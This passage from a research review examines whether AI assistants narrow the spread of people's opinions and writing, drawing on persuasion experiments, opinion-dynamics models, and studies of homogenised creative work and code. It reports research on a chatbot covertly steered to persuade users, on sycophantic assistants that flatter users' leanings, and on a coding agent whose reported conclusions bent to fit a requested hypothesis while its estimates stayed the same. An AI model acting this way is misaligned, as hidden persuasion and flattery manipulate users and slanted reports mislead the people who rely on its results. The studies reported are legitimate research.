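However, rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received an argument for the assigned side was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for UBI met more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. The arguments may have been too brief, since the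 sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They may also have faded quickly. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, though this group was not chosen at random.

In the opinion models' terms, a weak pull repeated over eight weeks did not visibly accumulate. Participants in this experiment started 2 to 4 points from the end of the scale that the chatbot argued for. The open conversation therefore had a pull of 0.12 to 0.25, in line with the other persuasion experiments. The full eight weeks of hidden arguments closed 1% to 3% of the gap.

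The hidden arguments also had a drawback for the provider, because people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. But the instructions were deliberately mild. Velez and colleagues did not test a model trained to persuade or one steered on many issues at once, though a company could do either. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

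### How many people an assistant reaches on one issue

The same experiment gives a rough upper bound on r. Each participant had about 64 conversations over the eight weeks. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. The share of people who raise a topic at least once can't exceed the average number of conversations per person about it. If those rates held throughout, at most about 3% of participants discussed abortion with the chatbot, 19% immigration and 45% the war.

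The real shares are probably well below these ceilings, because some people return to the same topic many times. UBI gives an idea of how much difference this makes. It was mentioned in 3.4% of conversations. If those mentions had been spread randomly across people, they would have reached almost 90% of the stealth group, but they reached 60%.

The ceilings let us estimate the largest plausible effect on the spread of opinion. Suppose 19% of people discuss immigration with an assistant that gives them all the same answer, the answer matches the population's average opinion, and the pull is 0.2. The standard deviation of opinion then falls by 3.5%. For abortion, with a reach of 3%, it falls by about half a percent. If only a seventh of the movement lasts, as in the 2026 study's later survey, the fall for immigration is also about half a percent. These estimates assume that every conversation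 about immigration has the pull of a deliberate attempt to persuade, but an ordinary question about visa rules would move opinions less.

They cover only eight weeks, however, and reach will grow over the years as more people ask. They also leave out conversations that affect political views without being about politics. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of the conversations in this experiment, and the answers could easily affect what people think of taxes or welfare.

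Other users seem to behave similarly. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of them and elections or voting in about 0.51%. Only about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics probably follow it closely, which tends to make them harder to persuade.

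### A chatbot that argues against everyone

In the UBI experiment, the chatbot had instructions to argue against UBI with every supporter and for it with every opponent. If it persuaded both groups, their opinions had to converge, even though it did not argue for the same position with everyone. Convergence between supporters and opponents is therefore not evidence of homogenisation in this experiment.

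For example, suppose one person is at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and another is at 8. A chatbot argues for 10 with the first and for 0 with the second, and each person moves a tenth of the way toward the position it argues for. They end up at 2.8 and 7.2, which cuts the distance between them by 27%, from 6 to 4.4. A source with the same pull at any fixed position would have cut it by 10%. This chatbot does the opposite of tailoring. If we take 5 as its own position, its s is about −1.7, whereas the tests of ordinary assistants gave values between 0 and 1.

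Researchers have good reason to make a chatbot argue against everyone, since this leaves people plenty of room to move and tests whether the chatbot can change minds instead of confirming them. The 266-person experiment by Jiang and colleagues also used this design, and the chatbot moved much more than the people did. We can learn about pull from these experiments, but any narrowing they produce comes from the design.

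Experiments in which the chatbot takes the same side with everyone avoid this problem. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model argued for a position chosen in advance, whether or not the participant already held it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had an AI argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election, so both candidates' supporters could hear the same side. Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which one version of their chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and another gave a balanced account. Afterwards, users of the first version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than users of the second. Nine weeks later the difference was 0.03.

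### Survey answers that drift on their own

A second trap can make a source appear to pull people together when nobody has changed their mind. Survey answers contain a random element, since people misread questions, hesitate between two options or answer differently on a bad day. The reliability of a measure, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that reflects real differences between people. Someone with a very high score probably has a high opinion, but is also likely to have had an upward error. The next error will probably be smaller, so on average the second answer is

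average opinion + ρ × (first answer − average opinion)

With a reliability of 0.8 and an average opinion of 5, people who first answer 9 average 8.2 the second time, and people who first answer 1 average 1.8. A simple before-and-after comparison makes it appear that everyone has moved a fifth of the way to the average. If they talked to a chatbot with a moderate position between the two answers, the chatbot would seem to have a pull of 0.2, as large as that of the persuasive conversations.

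Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It leaves the standard deviation unchanged, because new errors move some people's answers away from the mean while others move toward it. However, a graph of each person's movement against their first answer would look like strong convergence.

Researchers can remove the false pull by subtracting the movement of a control group, whose members answer twice without talking to the chatbot and drift in the same way as its users. They have to do this separately for each starting opinion. An unchanged average in the control group, as in the second autocomplete experiment, doesn't rule out drift, because upward and downward movements cancel out.

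Even with a control group, random errors in people's answers flatten the distance curve. A person who answers 1 is, on average, slightly closer to a source at 10 than the answer suggests. Under plain averaging, the measured curve has a slope of ρa instead of a, so a true pull a of 0.2 looks like 0.16 when the reliability ρ is 0.8. Errors also blur any sharp cut-off at ε, because some people who seem to be outside it are inside. Asking several questions before the experiment reduces both problems.

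### What is known about the distance curve

Most of the evidence suggests that people who disagree with an AI move further than people who agree with it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments was particularly effective at softening opposition voters' views, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In the 2026 study, the AI moved people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement 8.7 points more than human persuaders did, and people three quarters of the way up 3.7 points more.

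Some of this is due to the ends of the scale, since somebody who starts at 95 out of 100 can't move up by more than 5. A comparison of two broad groups also can't reveal the shape of the curve. Under plain averaging with a pull of 0.2, the 2025 averages would fit if all participants started at 53 on average and those who disagreed started at 24, which is quite plausible. But a curve that rises to about 15 points and then levels off could also fit them, as could one that falls again among people at the far end.

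Velez and colleagues come closest to measuring how people's movement varies with distance. They checked whether the effect depended on how far participants' views were from the middle of the scale. Because the chatbot argued for the opposite side, participants with stronger views were also farther from its position. Neutral participants were half the scale away from the end it argued for, and those with the strongest views were the whole scale away. The experiment therefore covers only distances of at least half the scale, where the rival rules disagree most.

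In the open conversation, people this far away moved toward the chatbot's side by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. That is hard to reconcile with a confidence bound narrower than half the scale, or with repulsion beyond that distance. Plain averaging also fits poorly. It predicts that people a whole scale away move twice as far as people half a scale away, which, given the average effect of 0.36, means movement should grow by at least 0.09 standard deviations per point of distance. Instead it fell by 0.078 per point, with a 95% range from about −0.15 to just below zero. The decline was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers left out neutral participants, so the far half of the curve could be flat or gently falling. For the hidden arguments, distance made no detectable difference, but those arguments moved people too little to show much about the shape of the curve.

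A serious limitation of this analysis is that everyone who was far from the chatbot's position also held a strong view, so we can't tell whether people resisted because the chatbot's position was distant or because they were sure of their own view. The chatbot may also have conceded more to people with strong views. Distance was not the only factor, since the open conversation moved UBI's supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and its opponents by only 0.22.

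Even within one experiment, the effect of the history summaries on different groups of readers depended on the summaries' slant. Those with a liberal slant moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by almost the same amount (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), which would leave the spread of opinions more or less unchanged. Those with a conservative slant moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no detectable effect on moderates or liberals, which looks more like bounded confidence and would widen the gap between the groups. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may write less persuasively when its instructions conflict with its own lean. They did not ask for readers' opinions beforehand, so a reader's general ideology is only a rough guide to how far their opinion was from the summary's.

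*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) also estimates a distance curve, for language models playing social media users. A simulated user was most likely to change its opinion when the other opinion was between 0.4 and 0.6 away on a scale 2 units long. At the maximum distance, the probability of a change was between 0.08 and 0.24, depending on the model. This resembles the curve in social judgement theory, but the models may have learned it from what people have written about persuasion, so it is weak evidence about how people behave.

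Most of these experiments would also miss the kind of bound Deffuant and colleagues had in mind, where people who disagree too much don't bother to talk. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to talk and usually had to exchange at least two or three messages. Outside a study, someone who finds an assistant's first reply absurd can close the window. People may also reject a source because of what they believe about its politics, even if its answer is close to their own view. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions if they saw it as politically biased.

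If the curve rises over the first half of the scale and is flat after that, the effect on the spread depends on where the assistant stands. With opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a pull of 0.2 over the rising part, an assistant at 1 lowers the standard deviation by about 10%, half as much as under plain averaging. An assistant at 0.5 lowers it by the full 20%, because nobody is more than half the scale away. Burn-Murdoch found that the main chatbots steer people toward positions well inside the range of public opinion, so the first half of the curve matters most for them. Counter-attitudinal experiments provide almost no information about that half.

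The data from the 2025 experiments could fill much of this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues published their replication materials. They recorded opinions on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation, included a control group, and gave the model one position per issue. An analyst could divide participants into ten bands by starting opinion, subtract the control group's movement within each band, and plot the remainder against distance from the model's position. If participants were spread evenly, each band would contain about 7,700 people. Even if only a tenth of them were controls and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error in each band would be less than 1 point, small enough to distinguish a rising curve from one that drops to zero. The data include people who strongly agreed with the model and people who strongly disagreed, so the analyst could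 also begin to separate the effect of distance from that of holding a strong view.

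## What happens to the spread of views and of writing after people use assistants

Combining the pull from one experiment with the tailoring from another only predicts how the spread of opinion will change. To measure the change, researchers have to record many people's opinions before and after they talk to an assistant and compare the standard deviations. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, did this with 4,088 Americans and found no narrowing. Many more studies have compared what people write with and without AI, and they usually find that the texts written with AI are more alike.

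### Conversations about policy

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know whether assistants change people's minds the way a well-run public discussion does. Their standard was the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the questionnaire again.

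Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls of this kind. The proposals concerned voting rules, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how AI chatbots should behave. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and none had instructions to argue for a side. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

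After the conversations, the standard deviation was 0.11 points higher on the political proposals and 0.10 points higher on those about chatbots. It had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, whereas the conversations barely changed it (+0.03).

About 44% of participants said an assistant had changed their views. Average support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, which did not happen in the control group. The conversations and the polls produced similar shifts in the mean but opposite changes in spread.

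The rise in spread is small, and the assistants may not have caused it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise (p < 0.01), but the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice. The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large fall in spread than for a rise. Suppose opinions started evenly spread over the scale, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A source that pulled everybody toward the same position with a strength of 0.2, like that of the persuasive conversations, would have lowered the standard deviation by almost 0.6. Hewitt and colleagues could detect a change about a sixth of that size.

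The assistant could still have drawn everybody slightly toward its own position without narrowing the overall range of opinion, because conversations also scatter people's views. Participants' answers on the political proposals changed by 0.94 points on average, some up and some down. If those changes had nothing to do with where people started, they would raise a standard deviation of 2.9 by about 0.2. The control group measures the scatter that comes from answering twice, but not the scatter that comes from people drawing different lessons from their conversations.

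The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some much more than others. This fits the earlier evidence that people who use different assistants may in effect share one source. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so moderate differences would be easy to miss.

The assistants did not narrow opinion as the polls did, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because assistants are more sycophantic than a fellow citizen from the other party would be. They did not test this, and sycophancy would explain only part of the result, because an assistant that agreed completely with every user (s = 1) would leave the standard deviation unchanged. To raise it, the assistant would have to take a more extreme position than the user's, or its approval would have to encourage users to go further than they had before. The polls also differed from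 the conversations in that participants met people who disagreed with them, read prepared material and spent far longer on the issues.

### Advice on decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that an assistant brought people's decisions closer together even though it was sycophantic. They asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. One was whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation.

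For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a lot or a little. They then either made their final choice immediately or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of the chats used an ordinary chatbot, and half used one instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the groups ended up 0.81 apart, a gap about 21% smaller. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was almost as wide as without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom they surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic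 assistant would widen the gap.

The result fits partial tailoring (s below 1). Conlon and Schwardmann add that people may know assistants flatter them and discount the flattery while keeping the useful information. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, and the gap closed more after conversations in which the chatbot gave more facts or more opposing arguments. These are correlations, though, and heavy users may differ from other people in many ways.

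The control group also stated a leaning before choosing, so the design accounts for regression to the mean. But the gap between the two groups is only one component of the overall spread. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward a common position, the standard deviation of choices would also have fallen by 21%. If half the participants had leaned each way, and the two groups had moved closer while the variation within each stayed the same, it would have fallen by only 5%. If the standard deviation within each group had also risen by about 7%, the overall standard deviation would not have fallen.

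Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and they account for much of the effect. In these tasks, people can move only by switching sides, so a little random switching pulls the group averages together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices for these three tasks, the overall reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically reliable.

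Ordinary assistants would probably have a similar effect on such decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including ones from September 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024.

### Closer in feeling, unchanged in opinion

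A chatbot can also change how far apart people believe they are. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their position. Each then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Half talked to an ally who agreed or an opponent who disagreed, as they would expect. The rest talked to an opponent who agreed or an ally who disagreed.

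Compared with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them, those who talked to an opponent who agreed with them ended up with an 11% smaller gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other one. The gap between how far they saw each party from their own position was also 19% smaller. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced the two gaps by 7% and 9%, but mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party and further from it. A researcher who looked only at the gaps would record less polarisation in both cases and miss this difference.

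Participants' own positions did not change by any detectable amount. The experiment also could not have measured the spread of opinion across the population, because each participant rated their own statement and there was no common scale. In bounded-confidence terms, the experiment is more relevant to who listens to whom. People who think the other party is closer to them might be more willing to listen to it, which could matter more in the long run than a small shift of opinion. At least four weeks later, however, nearly all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still felt further from their own party on the issue.

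### Why the results differ

The different measures explain part of the disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues measured the standard deviation, which rose by 3% to 4% if opinions started out evenly spread. Conlon and Schwardmann's narrower gap would mean the standard deviation fell by between 5% and 21% if the variation within each group did not grow. The party gap in *DeliberationBench* is also different from the gap between people who lean in opposite directions, because two people at opposite ends of the scale on ranked-choice voting may belong to the same party. An assistant could bring them closer together without moving either party's average.

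Half the topics in *DeliberationBench* concerned the behaviour of chatbots, and the spread rose by about as much on those as on the political topics. Few people can have had firm party views on chatbot behaviour, so this counts against the obvious explanation, political loyalty. Conlon and Schwardmann do expect flattery to do more harm where people's identity is at stake. They cite an experiment by Rathje and others in which ordinary models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues.

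Whether a task has a right answer doesn't explain the difference either, at least in the advice experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference in convergence between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and non-moral ones.

The task may matter more. In the advice experiment, people had formed their leaning only about a minute earlier, after reading a new problem, and the assistant had information that would help. In Friedkin and Johnsen's terms, they had little attachment to their first opinion. People who rated proposals on taxes or fossil fuels brought older views. They also had no decision to make and could use the conversation to explore whatever interested them, which would scatter their opinions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment has given the same people both kinds of task and measured the spread in the same way.

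In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed real quarrels with a sycophantic AI ended up surer that they were in the right than people who used an AI instructed not to be sycophantic. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the study did not compare them with people who had no AI to talk to. The advice experiment did compare an ordinary assistant with none, so the two results need not contradict each other. Both teams found that more flattery leaves people closer to their initial views.

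### Stories, ideas and polished prose

The evidence for convergence is much stronger for writing than for views. Sourati and colleagues rely largely on this evidence to argue that AI standardises thought. Language models learn the most common patterns in their training text, and further training on people's ratings makes their output more uniform still. The same few models then write or edit text for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom accept a suggestion because it is good enough. Sourati and colleagues argue that this reduces variety in language, perspective and ways of reasoning.

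Their support for these three claims is uneven. For language, they cite research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The texts became more alike in complexity, and the author's age, gender, personality and political affiliation became harder to predict from them. For perspective, much of the evidence concerns the models. GPT-3.5, for instance, answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times with far less variation than people show. The main evidence that people's views change is the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. But that experiment gave some participants a model that favoured social media and others a model that opposed it, and tools with opposite slants would drive their users apart.

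The polishing result is a reason not to infer people's opinions from their texts. The writers still belonged to the same parties as before, and their political differences had become less visible in the texts but no smaller.

Doshi and Hauser published an influential early result on creative work in 2024, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but those stories resembled each other more than stories written without it. A writer might therefore gain from using AI while readers as a group lose some variety.

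De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI and people who worked alone, and found that AI made the output more alike. Their checks suggested that publication bias did not explain this. The conference version of the paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.33, or a third of a standard deviation on whatever similarity score each study used. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. The figure does not mean that variety fell by a third.

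People seem to restore much of the variety that the models lack. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas that models produced alone with ideas from people, and the models' ideas were more alike in every comparison, with effects between 0.38 and 5.54. Even the smallest of these effects is larger than the meta-analysis's average for people who work with AI, although the scores and tasks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Measurements of a model's own output therefore probably overstate how much its users' work will converge.

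De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger convergence when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they did open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Public questions usually resemble the transport problem in that they have a limited number of familiar solutions.

Two further findings matter more for opinions, although each rests on few studies. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it also seemed to continue when people went on to new tasks without AI. If the second finding holds up, AI changes something in the person as well as the text, though the change may only be that people remember a chatbot's ideas for a while,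 as they do after seeing any set of examples.

### Bringing variety back

How an assistant takes part can change its effect on the range of people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), assistants that asked questions broadened that range. Assistants that offered suggestions narrowed it when people thought up unusual uses for objects, but not in a second experiment, where people invented products. Inventing a product made people look for a need or problem of their own, so they could treat the suggestions as inspiration.

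Changing a model's settings has worked less well. Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which model-written essays remained alike even when researchers increased the randomness of the output or told the model to write as different people. They also describe more promising methods, such as training a model on several good answers to each request, or having several models debate to produce a wider range of arguments. But they doubt that the added variety reflects real differences between people.

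Switching between assistants does not necessarily help either. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. A typical chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Turning up the chatbots' randomness produced nonsense. The experiment supplies the comparison with humans that was missing from the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*, though only for creativity tests.

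### Alike in wording, different in approach

Most of these studies used scores that reflect both wording and ideas. The two are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same names and layout but solve a problem by different methods. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data.

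An arbitrary programming habit spread faster after ChatGPT appeared. Programs that use random numbers often set a starting value, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of seeded programs that used 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 92% by May 2026.

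Burtch then measured the distance between the programs in each competition with two scores. One compared their literal text, and the other used a language model trained on code to compare their methods. Tests on artificial programs confirmed that the first score responded mostly to naming and the second mostly to method. By mid-2026, the average distance in text had fallen by about 9% since ChatGPT's release, while the distance in method showed no reliable change. The programs converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but not in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Programs by contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed also converged, so an influx of beginners does not explain the change.

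The finding on approach is less certain than the finding on wording. The data are consistent with a fall in the variety of approaches as steep as the fall in the variety of wording. Burtch found that competitions with more comments that seemed machine-written also had programs with slightly more similar approaches, an association about half as strong as the one for wording.

Burtch argues that people's work converges in the parts they leave to the assistant. Kaggle contestants choose their own algorithm because it affects whether they win, but let the assistant choose a seed because they don't care what it is. Kaggle rewards people for doing something different, so contestants have an unusually strong reason to make the important choices themselves. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work and wherever users think the assistant knows better than they do.

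*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens when AI makes all the choices. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and analysed it in very different ways. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task 20 times to each of two coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses and OpenAI's Codex ran 359, compared with 342 by a random sample of 20 human teams.

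Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it, but this depends on the measure of diversity. Codex ran about as many analyses as people did, but a typical pair of its analyses shared 70% of their methodological choices, compared with about 45% for pairs of human analyses and for pairs from Claude Code. Both agents also chose from a narrower set of countries than the human teams did. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

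The agents' conclusions were much easier to change than their estimates. When the instructions asked for results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's reports that supported it rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although the estimates hardly changed. Codex's share rose only from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20. On Kaggle, the wording was similar although the methods differed. Here, many different analyses reached nearly the same conclusion because every run had the same instruction. So variety at one level, such as wording, is a poor guide to variety at another, such as methods.

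### From similar texts to similar opinions

Texts becoming less varied would indicate that opinions had also become less varied only if the texts had grown more similar in the positions they took as well as in their wording, and if the writers had come to believe what they wrote.

A similarity score can rise even when writers' positions move apart. Suppose 80% of the distance between two texts comes from wording and 20% from the positions they take. If an assistant halves the differences in wording while the writers' positions move 10% further apart, the measured distance falls by 38% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.62). To detect the change in positions, researchers would have to score each text's position separately from its wording, as the studies of chatbots' political answers did.

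Whether writers come to believe the text probably depends on what they delegate. The two people who had an assistant tidy up their letters about a local tax delegated only the wording, so by Burtch's reasoning only their wording should converge. Someone who asks the assistant whether the tax is a good idea also delegates part of the judgement, so positions could converge too. The variety of the finished letters does not show which kind of request produced them.

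Delegation can't be the only cause, because the biased autocomplete tool shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of its suggestions. To link texts to opinions, researchers would need to collect both texts and numerical opinion ratings from the same people, with and without the assistant, and again some time later. The studies of stories, ideas and code didn't collect such ratings. The co-writing experiments did ask for opinions, but reported shifts in the mean.

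Uniform texts might also affect their readers. If letters, posts and comments from opposing camps all have the same measured tone, readers may think the camps are closer than they are. In a bounded-confidence model where people judge distance by what others write, this could bring some of them within range of each other, and their opinions could then actually converge. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a few messages can change how far away the other party seems without changing opinions. But it used a chatbot that openly took sides, and the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey.

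## When assistants learn from their users, and what lost variety does to collective accuracy

Developers train new models partly on recent writing from the web and on users' reactions to earlier answers, so what people write with one version of an assistant, or say after consulting it, can affect what the next version tells them. The assistant's position then moves with its users' opinions rather than staying constant.

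Part of this loop doesn't depend on retraining the assistant. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that people also read and repeat each other's machine-assisted writing. They cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

### An assistant that averages its users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added a source of this kind to DeGroot's averaging rule. Everyone in their model wants to know the same unknown quantity and starts with one private clue about it. The clues are equally good and their errors are independent, so the best available estimate is the plain average of all the clues. No further evidence arrives. People only talk to each other and consult the assistant:

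m(t + 1) = ρ m(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ(t)
xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + aᵢ m(t)

At each update, the assistant's position m becomes a mixture of its previous position and people's current opinions. Here ρ is the share of the previous position that it keeps (not the reliability of a survey answer), so when ρ is low, m moves quickly toward current opinions. The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the training data, and aᵢ is the assistant's pull on that person.

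Since people average their opinions with others' however far apart they are, they all end up with the same opinion with or without an assistant. The assistant affects only which opinion they agree on, and Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by how close that opinion is to the average of the original clues.

The two can differ because some people's clues count for more than others'. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are four times as likely to listen to a given member of their own group as to a given outsider. A fair average would give the majority's clues two thirds of the influence. Now add an assistant that gives the majority exactly two thirds of the training weight, and suppose the minority relies on it heavily (a pull of 0.6) and the majority only a little (0.1). The model then gives these results:

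| | Majority's influence on the final opinion |
|---|---|
| Fair average | 66.7% |
| Conversation without an assistant | 75.0% |
| Assistant with a rapid refresh (ρ = 0.1) | 75.8% |
| Assistant with a slow refresh (ρ = 0.9) | 70.4% |

The rapidly refreshed assistant makes matters slightly worse, although its training data represent both groups fairly. After a few rounds of conversation, both groups' opinions already lean toward the majority's clues. The assistant passes this mixture on to the minority, who would otherwise have heard more from each other. A slow refresh helps because the assistant's position still reflects what people thought before they influenced one another. As ρ approaches 1, the assistant becomes a constant source at the average of the original clues.

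The main theorem concerns a developer who does not know how segregated the society is or how much each group relies on the assistant. For given group sizes and a given range of segregation, there is a threshold for ρ below which practically no choice of training weights improves on conversation alone in every case, and above which some choices do. The threshold is at least one half.

"Every case" is a demanding standard because it includes societies where one group relies on the assistant almost completely and the other almost ignores it. For any one known society, Acemoglu and colleagues show that some range of training weights does at least as well as conversation alone, even with a rapid refresh. It is also hard to say which side of the threshold real assistants are on, because the model's rounds have no fixed length. If a round is a day of conversation and developers retrain every few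 months, ρ is close to 1, but an assistant that searches the web before each answer refreshes much faster.

Unrepresentative training data can do harm however fast the assistant learns. If both groups rely on the assistant equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the final opinion less accurate, and more segregation increases the error. Giving the minority more than half of the weight can correct the imbalance, but only when segregation is moderate and people do not rely on the assistant too much.

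Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general assistant with two specialised ones, in a society where each group has first-hand knowledge of a different topic. Two specialised assistants, each learning only from the group that knows its topic, improve accuracy on both topics. Replacing them with a single general assistant worsens accuracy on at least one topic, because that assistant uses the same training weights for both, and giving more weight to one group means giving less to the other. The result depends on this rather crude design, since a real general assistant could learn about crops mainly from farmers and about hospitals mainly from nurses.

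### Errors that pass between people and models

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow errors instead of opinions. They reduce a whole network of people to two numbers, the average person's error (E) and the AI's error (Q):

E(t + 1) = cE(t) + bQ(t)
Q(t + 1) = γQ(t) + (1 − γ)E(t)

The coefficient c is the part of society's error that people pass on to each other. It depends on how much of their information comes from other people, how much resharing amplifies errors, and how many errors survive checking. The coefficient b is the part of the AI's error that enters society after checking and any filter a regulator imposes. The AI keeps a share γ of its old error and takes the rest from society.

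Errors die out if c + b is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. The retraining speed, γ, affects how fast errors shrink or grow, but not which of the two happens. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, speed can determine whether the assistant helps at all.

For example, suppose people get 30% of their information from AI, checking removes 20% of errors in each round, and there is no filter. Then b is 0.24. If conversation passes errors on without amplifying them, c is 0.56, the sum is 0.8, and errors fade. Errors grow only if conversation amplifies them by more than about 36% per round. With 40% amplification, the sum is 1.024, and a filter that removes a tenth of the AI's errors brings it back to 1.

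In Bos and Bosi's model, a society where errors would die out without AI needs no filter, however much it relies on AI. They conclude that such a society needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, but their formula for the required filtering, though it rises with AI use, stays below zero. The AI in this model does not amplify errors as human conversation can, so it cannot destabilise a stable society. It can even stop errors from growing. With 40% amplification, errors would grow by 12% per round without AI, but they would shrink if people got half of their information from AI.

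An AI with a constant error that retraining never corrects is a greater danger in this model. The average person's error then settles at b/(1 − c) times the AI's error, which is about 55% of it in the example without amplification.

### Attachment, confidence bounds and separate audiences

Everyone in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues eventually agrees, so the model cannot show whether retraining makes opinions more alike than a fixed source would. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) addresses this with a model of writing style in which each writer settles somewhere between their preferred style and the assistant's. If all writers conform to the same degree, retraining changes the style they are drawn toward but leaves the differences between them as large as with a fixed assistant.

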